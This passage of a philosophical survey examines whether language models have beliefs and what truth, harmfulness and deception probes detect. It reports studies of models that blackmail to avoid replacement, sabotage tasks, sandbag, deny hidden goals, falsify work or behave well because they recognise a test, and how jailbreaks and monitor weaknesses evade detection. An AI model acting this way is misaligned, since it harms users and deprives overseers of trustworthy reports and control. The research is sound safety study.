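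We can't rule out that a model is sensitive to inferential rules just by describing how it was trained. A network trained only to reduce its errors on modular addition replaced memorised answers with a general procedure, so what a system learns can go well beyond the pairings in its training data. This doesn't show that the network treats the rule for modular addition as a standard.

Fenoglio argues that a speaker can undertake a commitment only within a practice where others can challenge the speaker, impose sanctions and withdraw entitlements. This argument doesn't depend on how models learn. He accepts that no behavioural test can establish that a system has such a position, and a map of its internal workings couldn't establish it either. He leaves open whether future institutions could give AI systems this position. Marchettoni (2025) also starts from Brandom but holds that being able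 to give reasons and ask for them is enough to bring an AI system into the space of reasons. On his view, behavioural tests would come much closer to settling the question.

Fenoglio's criterion makes good sense of responsibility but has an odd consequence if we also use it for understanding. Suppose a court ruled that a model must answer for its own statements and gave it a fund to pay for its mistakes. By this criterion, the ruling would bring the model closer to having the concept of red, even though its ability to use the word "red" would stay the same.

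A follower of Brandom could reply that the fund wouldn't make the model responsible, because the model wouldn't mind losing it. Sambrotta's 2023 article similarly argues that we can't hold machines responsible while they can't appreciate punishment or reward. But this reply makes responsibility depend partly on what the system is like, so evidence about its behaviour and internal states would matter after all.

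## Truth directions: when an internal state counts as a belief

A speaker may not believe a claim even when it has a responsibility to accept it. A model that writes "The side gate is closed" may have no view on whether it is, or its internal states may mark the sentence as false. Researchers have therefore tried to read a model's view from its activations. They look for a truth direction, which is a direction in activation space that separates statements the model takes to be true from those it takes to be false. Since they don't yet know what the model believes, most label statements by what is actually true and choose facts that the model should know.

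### Probes that missed the word "not"

In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) rebuilt and tested two early methods. The first came from Azaria and Mitchell (2023), who trained small neural networks to tell true statements from false ones using a language model's activations. Their 6,084 statements covered six subjects and included "Tripoli is a city in Libya" (true) and "The hyena has a freshwater habitat" (false). They tested each network on a subject left out of its training. The networks did fairly well, which suggested that they were detecting something true statements share across subjects.

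Burns and colleagues (2022) did without labels. They paired each statement with its negation and trained a probe to give the two statements probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ that minimise

(1 − p⁺ − p⁻)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second term keeps the probe from assigning 0.5 to every statement. The two terms sum to 0.16 for probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, but to only 0.0001 for 0.99 and 0.01, so training pushes the probe towards certainty however uncertain the model is. These probes were often more than 80% accurate, and slightly more accurate than the models' own answers. A model might therefore represent a statement as true and still output that it is false.

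Azaria and Mitchell's statements contained hardly any negations, so Levinstein and Herrmann wrote some, such as changing "The earth orbits the sun" to "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Anyone who believes the first should reject the second. They trained new probes on three late layers of Meta's 60-layer LLaMA-30B and tested them on negated statements about science and companies. The table shows the probes' accuracy, where guessing would give about 50%.

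| Layer | Science | Science, negated | Science, negated, after extra training | Companies | Companies, negated | Companies, negated, after extra training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 52 | 81% | 37% | 60% | 74% | 43% | 60% |
| 56 | 82% | 37% | 57% | 77% | 46% | 63% |
| 60 | 83% | 41% | 53% | 72% | 56% | 57% |

A probe that ignored "not" would be right about a negation exactly when it was wrong about the original, which is roughly 18% of the time for science. The probes' actual accuracy fell between that rate and chance. For the extra training, the researchers added the original version of every test statement and a set of negations from the other subject, but the probes still did little better than chance.

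Burns and colleagues' method did no better, with accuracy between 50% and 57%. At the last layer, the probe's output averaged 0.97 for statements without a negation and 0.04 for those with one. The probe had learned to detect the word "not", which satisfies both terms of the formula almost perfectly.

Adding negations to the training data would fix this mistake, but other properties also coincide with truth on any list of statements that researchers can label with confidence. Most of the true statements are also widely believed and appear in textbooks. A probe that detected what most people believe would pass the negation test too, since people who accept a statement usually reject its negation. It would classify a popular misconception as the model's own belief.

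### Four standards

The same two philosophers went on to ask what a probe for belief should be looking for. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* proposes four standards, each of which a representation can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- **Accuracy:** it is mostly right about things the model should know.
- **Coherence:** it treats logically related statements consistently.
- **Uniformity:** it works in the same way across different subjects.
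- **Use:** the model relies on it, as one relies on a belief, to decide what to output.

Accuracy and use correspond roughly to two of Harding's criteria for representation, while coherence and uniformity are specific to belief.

The case for accuracy resembles the philosopher Donald Davidson's point about interpreting someone who speaks an unknown language. We start by assuming that the speaker is right about obvious things, such as whether it is raining. If our translation made them wrong about the rain every day, we would suspect the translation. True beliefs should also help explain why a model does its tasks well. But researchers can check accuracy only where they know the answer, so they cannot apply the standard directly to "Humans have free will" or a forecast for 2050.

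Recent probes are very accurate on simple facts but much less accurate on statements that take several steps to check. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained a linear probe at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B. They scored each probe by how often it rated a random true statement above a random false one, so 0.5 is chance. Statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" gave nearly perfect scores from the fourth of 32 layers. For "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five cities, the score was 0.82 at layer 25. For equations with three operations, such as (37 + 15)/(12 − 8) = 13, the score was as low as 0.59 when they asked the model whether the equation was correct.

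The low score for arithmetic may be weak evidence about truth directions, because Poulis and colleagues didn't check whether the model itself could tell whether these sums were correct. If it couldn't, it probably had no belief for the probe to find.

### Probabilities that fit together

A person can be more or less confident of something, and so might a model. The usual standard of coherence for degrees of confidence is that they obey the axioms of probability. Let A be "Paris is in France" and B be "Proust was French". The axioms require that

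P(not A) = 1 − P(A)

P(A) + P(B) − 1 ≤ P(A and B) ≤ the smaller of P(A) and P(B)

The upper limit holds because "A and B" can't be true unless each part is. The lower limit comes from adding the chances that each part is false. If A has a 10% chance of being false and B has a 20% chance, the chance that at least one is false is at most 30%, so the chance that both are true is at least 70%.

| P(A) | P(not A) | P(B) | P(A and B) | Result |
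|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.75 | Coherent |
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.75 | Incoherent: A and its negation add up to 1.2 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.85 | Incoherent: "A and B" is more probable than B |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | Incoherent: "A and B" is below 0.7 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.05 | Coherent, but wrong about France and Proust |

The last row shows why accuracy is required as well as coherence. But researchers can test coherence without knowing the answers. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a model that is 70% confident that it is even should be 30% confident that it is odd. A coherent model should also give the same probability to different descriptions of the same scene, such as "The cup is to the right of the dog" and "The dog is to the left of the cup."

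The first results on the negation test were encouraging. *Truth is Universal* (Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, 2024) reports a classifier that separated simple true and false statements with 94% accuracy using two directions, one for truth and another that reverses when a statement contains "not". Poulis and colleagues found that the balance between these directions changes from layer to layer. Between layers 4 and 10 of Llama-3.1-8B, a probe trained on plain statements ranked negated ones almost exactly backwards. By the middle layers, it worked well on negations and conjunctions.

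Poulis and colleagues connect the early reversal to Levinstein and Herrmann's findings. But Levinstein and Herrmann used only the last few layers of their model, where this account predicts success. Their older model or more flexible probes may have caused the failure.

Probes can also fail on relations other than negation. Anyone who accepts "Seven is larger than two" must reject "Seven is smaller than two". *How High Is 0.6?* (2026), a re-examination of published probe results, looks at linear probes from Marks and Tegmark (2023) that were trained on "larger than" and tested on "smaller than". The probe was right 7% of the time in a model with 13 billion weights and 55% of the time in one with 70 billion. A classifier that saw only the wording was always wrong, perhaps because a sentence that begins with a big number is usually true with "larger" and false with "smaller". The smaller model's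 probe seems to have learned mostly the same shortcut.

Even the successes do not establish coherence as the axioms define it. Poulis and colleagues use a score that depends only on how a probe ranks statements. A probe that gave 0.9 to every true statement and 0.6 to every false one would score perfectly, even though the probabilities of each statement and its negation would add up to 1.5 instead of 1.

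The four standards also apply only to a model's beliefs at a single moment. They don't specify how those beliefs should change when the model learns something, as in the tests where researchers withdrew a reason and asked again. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* leaves that question open, partly because methods for comparing a model's beliefs over time are still undeveloped.

### One direction or many?

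Uniformity makes probes useful for questions nobody knows the answers to. If the same direction marks truth for cities, numbers and plants, researchers have some reason to trust it on whether a job applicant is suitable. Without uniformity, they would need labelled answers to train a new probe for each subject.

The evidence is mixed on whether truth probes generalize to new kinds of statements. *How High Is 0.6?* reports that probes trained on number comparisons using both "larger" and "smaller" were 97% accurate on statements about Spanish-English translations, compared with 49% from wording alone. Poulis and colleagues' probe for one-step sums also separated true from false statements about cities almost perfectly. But a probe trained on lists of two cities scored only 0.57 on lists of five. A probe trained on the longer lists scored 0.82, so the information was present but in a different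 direction.

The truth direction for the same statements can also change with the setting. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before simple facts about cities, the truth direction was almost at right angles to the one without the question. A person's belief about where Paris is doesn't normally depend on whether someone has just asked about it. With the question added, however, the probe for one-step sums transferred perfectly to the facts about cities.

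*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) tries to explain such results by proposing that models have truth directions of every degree of generality, from ones that cover nearly all subjects to ones that cover only one. Probes trained on one of five kinds of truth, including logical, ethical and fictional truth, mostly worked on the others but failed on sycophantic lies, in which a model tells users what they want to hear. A probe trained on all the kinds of data together did well on all of them, so a general direction exists.

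This satisfies uniformity in one sense, because a single probe works everywhere it has been tried. It helps less with the practical problem, because the researchers needed labelled examples of sycophantic lies to find a direction that covers them, and the next unfamiliar kind of statement might also need labelled examples.

When a model plays a character, it is unclear whose beliefs a probe should read. If a model playing a conspiracy theorist writes that the moon landing was faked, a probe could classify the sentence as false, as most people would, or as true, as the character would. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight published probes on 8,916 responses from three models playing such characters, and many of the probes failed to flag the falsehoods reliably. Deception monitors have a related weakness. The activation probes tested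 in *Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) did much worse on models trained to hold hidden beliefs.

### Does the model use what the probe reads?

A probe can be accurate without reading a belief. Levinstein and Herrmann imagine someone who forecasts share prices by asking an uncle who is always wrong and then predicting the opposite. The forecasts are accurate and depend entirely on what the uncle says, but they aren't the uncle's beliefs, because he invests his own money on the opposite assumption. To find his beliefs, we have to look at what guides his decisions.

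*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* gives an example of how to test whether a model uses an internal state as a belief. A user is going out in the rain, wants to stay dry, and can take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. The model recommends the umbrella. Researchers then shift the activations for "Umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood. If the model now recommends the newspaper, it was probably using that state as a belief.

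This is harder to test in general than the use of grammatical number, because a plural subject calls for "are", while the effect of a belief on the output depends on the model's aims. A model trying to help and a model trying to deceive would both benefit from knowing about umbrellas, but they would give different advice.

In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (August 2026), Palit, Draye and colleagues reported a result that seems to threaten this standard. For each prompt given to Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, they traced one circuit of features that contributed to a probe's score for a concept and another of features that contributed to the next token. They then switched off the features found in only one circuit, and those found in both. The table shows the results for toxicity (abusive language) and truth.

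| Features switched off | Toxicity score | Next token changed | Truth score | Next token changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 102.5 | 0% | 41.9 | 0% |
| Only in the concept's circuit | 41.3 | 0% | 29.8 | 25% |
| Only in the output's circuit | 101.8 | 100% | 41.8 | 100% |
| In both circuits | 36.5 | 38% | 2.9 | 67% |

Palit and colleagues conclude that the circuits for encoding a concept and for producing output do not overlap causally, so that "knowing and saying" are separate processes. The separation is fairly clear for toxicity, since the model can lose more than half of its toxicity score and still produce the same token every time. If truth behaved like this, a truth direction could be accurate, coherent and uniform but fail the standard of use, because it made no difference to what the model wrote.

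But the separation is weakest for truth, as Palit and colleagues acknowledge. More than half of the features in the truth circuit also belong to the output circuit, and switching off these shared features nearly eliminated the truth score and changed two-thirds of the tokens. A second model, Llama-3.2-1B, adds little evidence because its truth probe was only 55% accurate at the layer they examined.

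The overlap doesn't establish use either. Features that respond to "Japan" and "Tokyo" might contribute both to the truth score for "The capital of Japan is Tokyo" and to whatever the model writes next. Switching them off would then change both, even if the model never used its assessment of the statement. An unchanged token also doesn't prove that the model isn't using a belief, since the first word after a complete sentence often doesn't depend on whether the sentence was true. The umbrella test avoids both problems because it changes only the truth state and uses a question whose answer should depend on that state.

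Switching off the output-specific features changed every token but barely changed the truth score. This part of the result is what we should expect of beliefs, since people can also say something different without changing their minds. So the standard of use should require only that a belief make a difference when the model's task depends on whether the statement is true, not that it determine the next word.

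### Belief as the best explanation of behaviour

All four standards assume that we should look for beliefs inside the model. Goldstein and Levinstein use "representationalism" for the view that beliefs are internal states with the right role. Its main rival is interpretationism, which Davidson and Daniel Dennett defended. Interpretationists hold that a system has beliefs and desires if its behaviour is complex enough and is best explained by attributing them. On this view, its desires are the goals that its actions promote, and its beliefs are whatever would have to be true for those actions to succeed. If someone who wants to stay dry takes an umbrella, we infer that they expect rain, regardless of the format in which their brain stores this.

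On this view, a system can't have either beliefs or desires without the other, so a model with a perfect internal map of Manhattan but no goals would have no beliefs about Manhattan. Goldstein and Levinstein think that producing text gives a model enough scope for action to have beliefs, since a person who could act only by writing would still have them. They cite experiments with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide some money and the other accepts or refuses. ChatGPT running GPT-3.5 tended to make higher offers if it had previously been the player who responds.

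They consider instability the most serious problem for this approach. If a small change in wording makes a model act quite differently, no single set of beliefs and goals explains its behaviour. One reply is that each conversation creates a separate agent with its own beliefs. Another is that the varied behaviour serves one stable goal, such as pleasing the user.

On the first reply, the agent in the conspiracy theorist conversation may really believe that the moon landing was faked, while on the second, the model is playing along without believing it. An interpretationist would choose between the replies by looking at more behaviour, such as whether the model corrects itself as soon as the user asks a serious question. A representationalist would also want to know whether the model's internal states represent the statement as true or false during the role-play.

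*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* gives two practical reasons for examining a model's internal states to find its beliefs. We can learn which of two events a person thinks is more likely by letting them choose which one to bet a dollar on, but a model can't collect the winnings. The paper also described models in 2024 as unable to plan over long periods, which limited how much their behaviour could reveal about their beliefs. This second reason is weaker now that models carry out long tasks with software tools.

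An imaginary case shows the disagreement. Suppose a model plans outings in a city whose old bridge closes on Sundays. However users phrase their requests, it reroutes Sunday walkers, warns cyclists about the closure and moves a picnic on the far bank to Saturday. Researchers look for a truth direction but find that each subject needs its own probe, and that changing what the probes read has no effect on the plans. An interpretationist would say that the model believes the bridge closes on Sundays, because that belief explains more of what it does than anything else would. By the four standards, the model has no belief-like representation, although the two philosophers accept that a model might track the truth piecemeal.

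The verdicts could also be reversed if the model had an accurate, coherent and uniform truth direction that controlled its answers to true-or-false questions, but its plans changed with every rewording of the prompt. It would come close to meeting the four standards, but an interpretationist would find no stable behaviour to explain.

Interpretationism seems more convincing about the reliable planner, but if only behaviour matters, Block's machine, with its vast store of ready-made conversations, has beliefs about everything it can discuss. In *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, Budding (2025) develops a middle position from the philosopher Martin Davies's account of tacit knowledge. It requires related answers to have a common internal cause, but it doesn't require an internal label for truth. Her main example is an experiment by Meng and colleagues (2022), who edited a language model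 so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Berlin. The model then gave matching answers to reworded questions and described passing the Brandenburg Gate on the way to the tower.

Budding's requirement would distinguish the planner from Block's machine, though she doesn't claim that tacit knowledge amounts to belief. If one internal structure determined how the planner treats the bridge, changing that structure would affect the plans for the walkers, the cyclists and the picnic together. In Block's machine, someone would have to change each stored reply that mentions the bridge separately.

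## Harm, deception and written principles: claims about safe models

Whether a model has beliefs or understands anything matters most when someone relies on the answer. Chen and colleagues point out that people already use evidence about machine understanding to support safety claims. In a common line of reasoning, researchers find a direction in a model's activations that separates harmful requests from harmless ones, conclude that the model understands harm, and then conclude that it will avoid harm in untested situations. Each of these claims needs its own evidence.

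| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The model has a state for harm | The state follows harm even where harm comes apart from what usually accompanies it, such as alarming words or a refusal |
| The model understands harm | It applies the concept correctly to unfamiliar kinds of harm and draws the right conclusions |
| The model acts on that understanding | The concept controls its choices, including when avoiding harm conflicts with its instructions or goals |
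| It will do so in new situations | It passes tests unlike its training, and there is some reason to expect the untested cases to go the same way |

A person can meet the standard in the first two rows and fail the third. A successful swindler understands deception very well.

### Harm without refusal

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, so harm and refusal usually occur together. Earlier research had found a single direction that controls refusal, and people often assumed that it represented harmfulness. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption with harmful requests that a model had accepted and harmless requests that it had refused.

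They compared activations at the last token of the user's request and at the last token of the whole prompt, which follows the markers that end the user's turn. At the end of the prompt, activations for harmful requests that the model accepted resembled those for harmless requests it accepted, so activations at that point tracked whether the model was about to accept the request. At the end of the request, the activations tracked whether the request was harmful.

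Shifting a model's activations along either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction makes it refuse harmless requests, so the researchers couldn't distinguish the two directions by refusals alone. They added the question "Could this user prompt cause harm?" and told the model to answer "Certainly" or "No". For harmless requests, shifting the activations along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while shifting them along the refusal direction usually left it at "No".

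A reader of the online summary of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* objected that answering "No" isn't the same as refusing. The researchers replied that the refusal direction may mostly promote the words that models use to refuse. If so, it would promote "No" however the model judged the request, and the unchanged answer would be weak evidence that its judgement stayed the same. The change to "Certainly" doesn't have this problem and is good evidence that the harmfulness direction represents something other than refusal.

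The harmfulness direction may still not represent harm in general. It varies more between categories of risk than the refusal direction does, so a model might have several narrower concepts of harm. The direction might also represent "the kind of request that safety rules forbid". Researchers could test this with a harmful request that breaks no obvious rule, such as one for a walnut cake recipe from a user who has mentioned that their guest is allergic to nuts.

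The same study shows that a state for harm doesn't guarantee harmless behaviour, because an attacker can remove the refusal and leave the recognition of harm in place. Some jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around safety training, weakened the refusal signal but left the harmfulness signal strong. Fine-tuning a model to accept harmful requests also barely changed its harmfulness state.

This makes the state useful for monitoring. A classifier that read harmfulness from a Qwen2 model's activations was 75% accurate on jailbreaks that rely on persuasion, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate model built to detect unsafe content. *HARC* (2026) fine-tunes models so that the two directions work together. But it also reports that jailbreaks suppress both directions before the model starts its answer, so a monitor that relies on the harmfulness signal may miss some attacks.

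### What a deception probe detects

People can usually judge whether a request is harmful by reading it, but whether a statement is deceptive depends on what the speaker believes and intends. In 2025, Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, trained a linear probe to detect an intention to deceive.

Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) describe the method in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*. A model is told to pretend to be either an honest person or a deceptive person making statements about the world. The same true statement follows either instruction, for example that the blue whale is the largest mammal. The probe learns to tell from the activations which instruction the model received. Its training data leave out the last five tokens of each statement so that it can't learn to detect whether the finished statement is true.

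The probe did well on stories about insider trading and on models that deliberately underperformed in tests. Apollo's researchers reported that it caught at least 96% of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. Cooney later found a discrepancy in the code that set the threshold for flagging a response, and correcting it lowered the 96% figure to 73.2%.

Both of Apollo's instructions ask the model to pretend, so the probe may have learned to detect a model playing a dishonest character. Probes of this kind often flag fiction and role-play. Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 such probes on a small Google model, varying the instructions, statements, layer and tokens. The choice of instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variation in performance.

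On a test in which models contradict facts they know, a probe trained with Apollo's wording scored 0.374, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Instructions about being dishonest under pressure raised this to 0.697. Across ten tests, choosing the best instructions for each one raised the average from 0.689 to 0.797, but the researchers chose them after seeing the results, which inflates the higher figure. Probes trained on examples from the test itself scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. The activations almost always contained the information needed to detect deception, but in different directions for different kinds of deception.

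In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) tested probes for detecting lies on a model that falsely denied having dangerous knowledge. A probe trained on other kinds of lies scored 0.14, so it usually rated the lies as more honest than the honest answers. A probe trained on this kind of lie, and applied after a follow-up question, scored 0.94.

### Labels that depend on beliefs and intentions

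Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers can't yet evaluate deception probes properly because they lack examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. The dangerous case is strategic deception, a systematic attempt to give someone a false belief in order to achieve something. A poker player does this by bluffing to influence what the opponent thinks. A stick insect misleads birds without attempting anything, and a dog that whines at the door, then plays in the garden, may only have learned that whining opens doors. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice is probably more like the dog than the poker player.

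Role-play makes dishonesty even harder to label. One benchmark casts the model as a secret service agent who has a security breach to hide from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro told the President that the documents were safe, but it also described its own rigid posture and steady voice, as a novelist would. The benchmark counts this as dishonest, although the model may not have been trying to fool anyone. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini who would write such prompts, it often guessed an AI safety researcher.

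A prompt can also change what a model believes. When told that it was Qwen, a different company's model, Gemini kept to this identity under most questioning. It did not do so when told to *pretend* to be Qwen. If the first prompt really changed its belief, then "I am Qwen" was a sincere mistake, and a perfect lie detector would not flag it. A test that labelled the answer a lie would wrongly count this as an error by the detector.

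A language model's beliefs are hard to infer from its behaviour when we are also unsure of its aims, and in an ordinary conversation its only behaviour is talk. Smith and colleagues therefore expect to learn more from studying agents, whose actions can contradict what they say.

In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) avoid the question of intention by looking only for statements that the model believes to be false. They count a model as believing something if the conversation clearly establishes it, if the model says it when nothing pushes it to say otherwise, or if the model could not have done well in training without learning it. Most of their 163,016 training conversations meet the first condition, so the labels don't depend on which model they probe. Their definition excludes misleading but true statements.

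The method detects sabotage by checking whether a denial of it would be false. After each of an agent's actions, it inserts a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and compares the probe's readings for the answers "No" and "Yes". In tests where agents secretly pursued a second task, the best probe scored 0.987, slightly higher than the 0.977 scored by the best monitor that read only the agent's actions.

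The probes also worked when the text alone didn't reveal the lie. Two models denied having the same hidden goal, one truthfully and one falsely, and a probe told the denials apart with a score of 0.995. It scored above 0.9 on five of eight models with hidden goals. Earlier probes had done little better than chance on similar models in Cooney's study. But Hollinsworth and colleagues removed unclear cases by keeping only the lies that a monitor of the model's written reasoning had flagged and the honest denials that it hadn't. Simply comparing how likely each model was to admit or deny having lied did about as well, with a median of 0.913 against the probe's 0.908.

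One of the eight models promoted a fictional company, Bird Labs, to business customers and behaved normally with users on the free tier. At a threshold that allowed 2% false alarms, the probe caught 94% of the model's false denials to business customers but only 2% of the same denials to free users. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the character the model adopts for free users doesn't believe it has the goal. That may be right, but a researcher could use the same explanation for any lie the probe missed.

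They offer more support in the case of a model trained to do badly at maths. The probe scored only 0.63 on the model's denials, but 0.93 once the conversation included an example of the behaviour. The example may have cued the model's goal. It also made the denial contradict something earlier in the conversation, and the probe had mostly learned to detect such contradictions.

Even a probe with accurate labels can be hard to use. *AgentDecept* (2026) reports a probe that scored 0.979 for falsified results but caught only 18.9% of cases when the threshold allowed false alarms on 1% of neutral turns. If those rates held for single turns and 10 turns in 10,000 were deceptive, the probe would catch about two of the ten and raise about 100 false alarms.

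### Teaching a model the reasons

AI companies also make claims about understanding when they train models on written principles. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, explains why Claude should behave in certain ways and keeps firm rules for some high-stakes cases. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as the company's formal framework for how its models behave. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised it around five values and removed much of the detailed guidance on style, because it thinks more capable models need judgement in situations the instructions don't cover. Both companies are betting that a model that has learned the reason for a rule will do better in cases the rule doesn't mention.

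In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) first tested this using preferences about cheese. They trained one copy of a small Llama model on documents explaining that it likes affordable things, and another on documents explaining that it likes American things. They then trained both copies on the same conversations, which expressed preferences such as cream cheese over Brie. The first model went on to prefer cheaper items when asked about art, transport and fashion, and the second took more pro-American positions on political questions. The conversations were consistent with both values, and the documents determined which value each model applied to new subjects.

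They then tested the method on safety, using a scenario in which a model working as a company's email agent encounters information that it may be replaced and can prevent this by doing harm. Training on documents about the principles, and then on simple conversations that apply them, cut the rate of harmful actions from 68% to 5% in one Qwen model and from 54% to 7% in another. Training on conversations with written reasoning, but without the documents, left the rates at 48% and 14%. With enough of these conversations, though, the second model did about as well without the documents.

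Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, report similar results for Claude Sonnet 4 in stories where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. Training on about 10,000 examples of an AI declining such opportunities lowered the rate of misconduct only from 22% to 15%. Examples in which the AI also reasoned about its values lowered it to about 3%. The most efficient training data consisted of thoughtful advice to users facing ethical dilemmas, with no opportunities for misconduct by the AI itself. It reduced misconduct to about 1% with 28 times less text than the best set of examples in which the AI declined such opportunities.

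The advice is unlike the test, so the model can't simply have learned to recognise the test's plot. It is less clear that the *reasons* in the advice made the difference. Claude had rewritten each piece of advice to match the constitution. Without this step the rate was 19%, but the rewriting probably improved more than the reasoning. Making the training conversations more varied by adding descriptions of software tools also reduced misconduct, even though the model never needed the tools.

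Li and colleagues made a more controlled comparison by adding either explanations or an equal length of more detailed rules to a set of five rules. Both additions reduced harmful behaviour, but explanations were better at preventing models from reinterpreting a safety rule to justify doing harm. In one Qwen model, the rate of this failure was 20% with the five rules alone, 12% with more detailed rules and 2% with explanations.

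Teaching a model a reason doesn't always shape what it does later. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) used about 56,000 documents to teach a Llama model that exploiting flaws in its training tasks is compatible with good behaviour, because it helps developers find the flaws. The documents were meant to stop the model from misbehaving in other ways after it learned to exploit such flaws, but they did not.

### Understanding a value without endorsing it

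Before this kind of training, a Claude model in one of the blackmail stories wrote that using an engineer's affair as leverage could count as blackmail and was an ethical grey area. It then put its assigned goal first and treated blackmail as the most effective approach. The model applied the concept correctly but lacked endorsement, which means treating the value as a reason that governs one's own choices.

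People can understand a value without endorsing it. A historian can explain what a medieval code of honour required, and predict what a knight would have done, without feeling bound by the code. So questions about what a value means, or what someone who held it would do, can't show whether a model endorses it. A better test gives the model something to lose by acting on the value, as when the email agent is replaced. But if the model recognises the test, as Gemini seemed to when it guessed that safety researchers had written its prompts, good behaviour may show only that it understands what the testers want.

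A model could also endorse a value it understands poorly. When a model bends a safety rule to excuse harm, it may be rationalising, or it may have misunderstood the rule. Explaining the rules nearly eliminated this failure in one model, but that result fits either possibility, because explanations may both clarify a rule and make it more persuasive.

If a model endorses a value, rewording a question shouldn't change its judgement. Kutasov and colleagues found two cases where it did. Sonnet 4 behaved worse in a story about sabotaging cancer research when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. Models trained on the constitution also answered differently when asked "what do you think" instead of "what does Claude think", and this difference remained even in Claude Opus 4.5.

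Kutasov and colleagues take the gap to mean that the model doesn't fully identify with the Claude character. If so, it is partly like the historian, able to report Claude's values without holding all of them. They also found that models that remembered more of the constitution blackmailed less, so the models had learned more than how to recite it. But neither comparison tests the effect of rewording the same dilemma in many ways while keeping the name and the question unchanged.

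### Can safety do without understanding?

Some researchers would set aside the question of what a model understands, because it may not matter if the model behaves well and a monitor catches it when it doesn't. Cooney describes one version of this view, the "weak hope" for lie detectors, in which a probe can be useful as one auditing tool among several even if it detects general misbehaviour rather than lying. The aim is to prevent harm, and a model could have harmful goals that it isn't aware of and so couldn't lie about. Smith and colleagues also consider doing without mental states, for instance by measuring whether a model behaves differently when it is more obvious that someone is testing it.

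*AgentDecept* used a probe to detect falsified work by Gemini agents. The probe read the activations of a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, while that model processed a record of what the agents had done. It detected falsified work fairly well, even though it can't have been reading Gemini's intentions.

The usual reply is that safety claims go beyond the cases anyone has tested, so they need some account of what the model learned. If both models in the cheese experiment had been tested only on cheese, their identical answers would have given no hint that one would go on to favour cheap furniture and the other American politics. Only a claim about which value each had learned could have predicted that. The transfer tests on planetary orbits relied on the same idea.

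Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, had a blackmail rate close to zero after training on stories like those in the test. Yet it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training, so judging its safety by the test score alone would have been too optimistic. *Understanding AI from the Inside* adds that safety measures based on behaviour aren't robust against a model that only appears to share its developers' aims.

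The same question applies to monitors. According to Smith and colleagues, a detector will generalise only if the cases it needs to catch have something internal in common. Interrogation works as well as it does because people often show stress when they lie. But a chess program can play the same kind of attack repeatedly without any internal state that represents it, because each move comes from a fresh search. If deception in models were like this, a probe that caught every known example might miss the next one.

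Those who want to drop talk of understanding can accept most of this reply. They can say "The model learned to prefer cheap things" without adding that it understands thrift. They can also test more widely and keep monitoring after release. How much explanation they need depends on how far they want to extrapolate. To rely on a monitor that passes suspicious actions to a human reviewer, they need little more than its good recent record on similar work. They need more explanation to claim that a model wouldn't sabotage its developer even if it were sure of getting away with it, because a test can't easily create that certainty, and a model that recognized the test might behave well for that reason alone.
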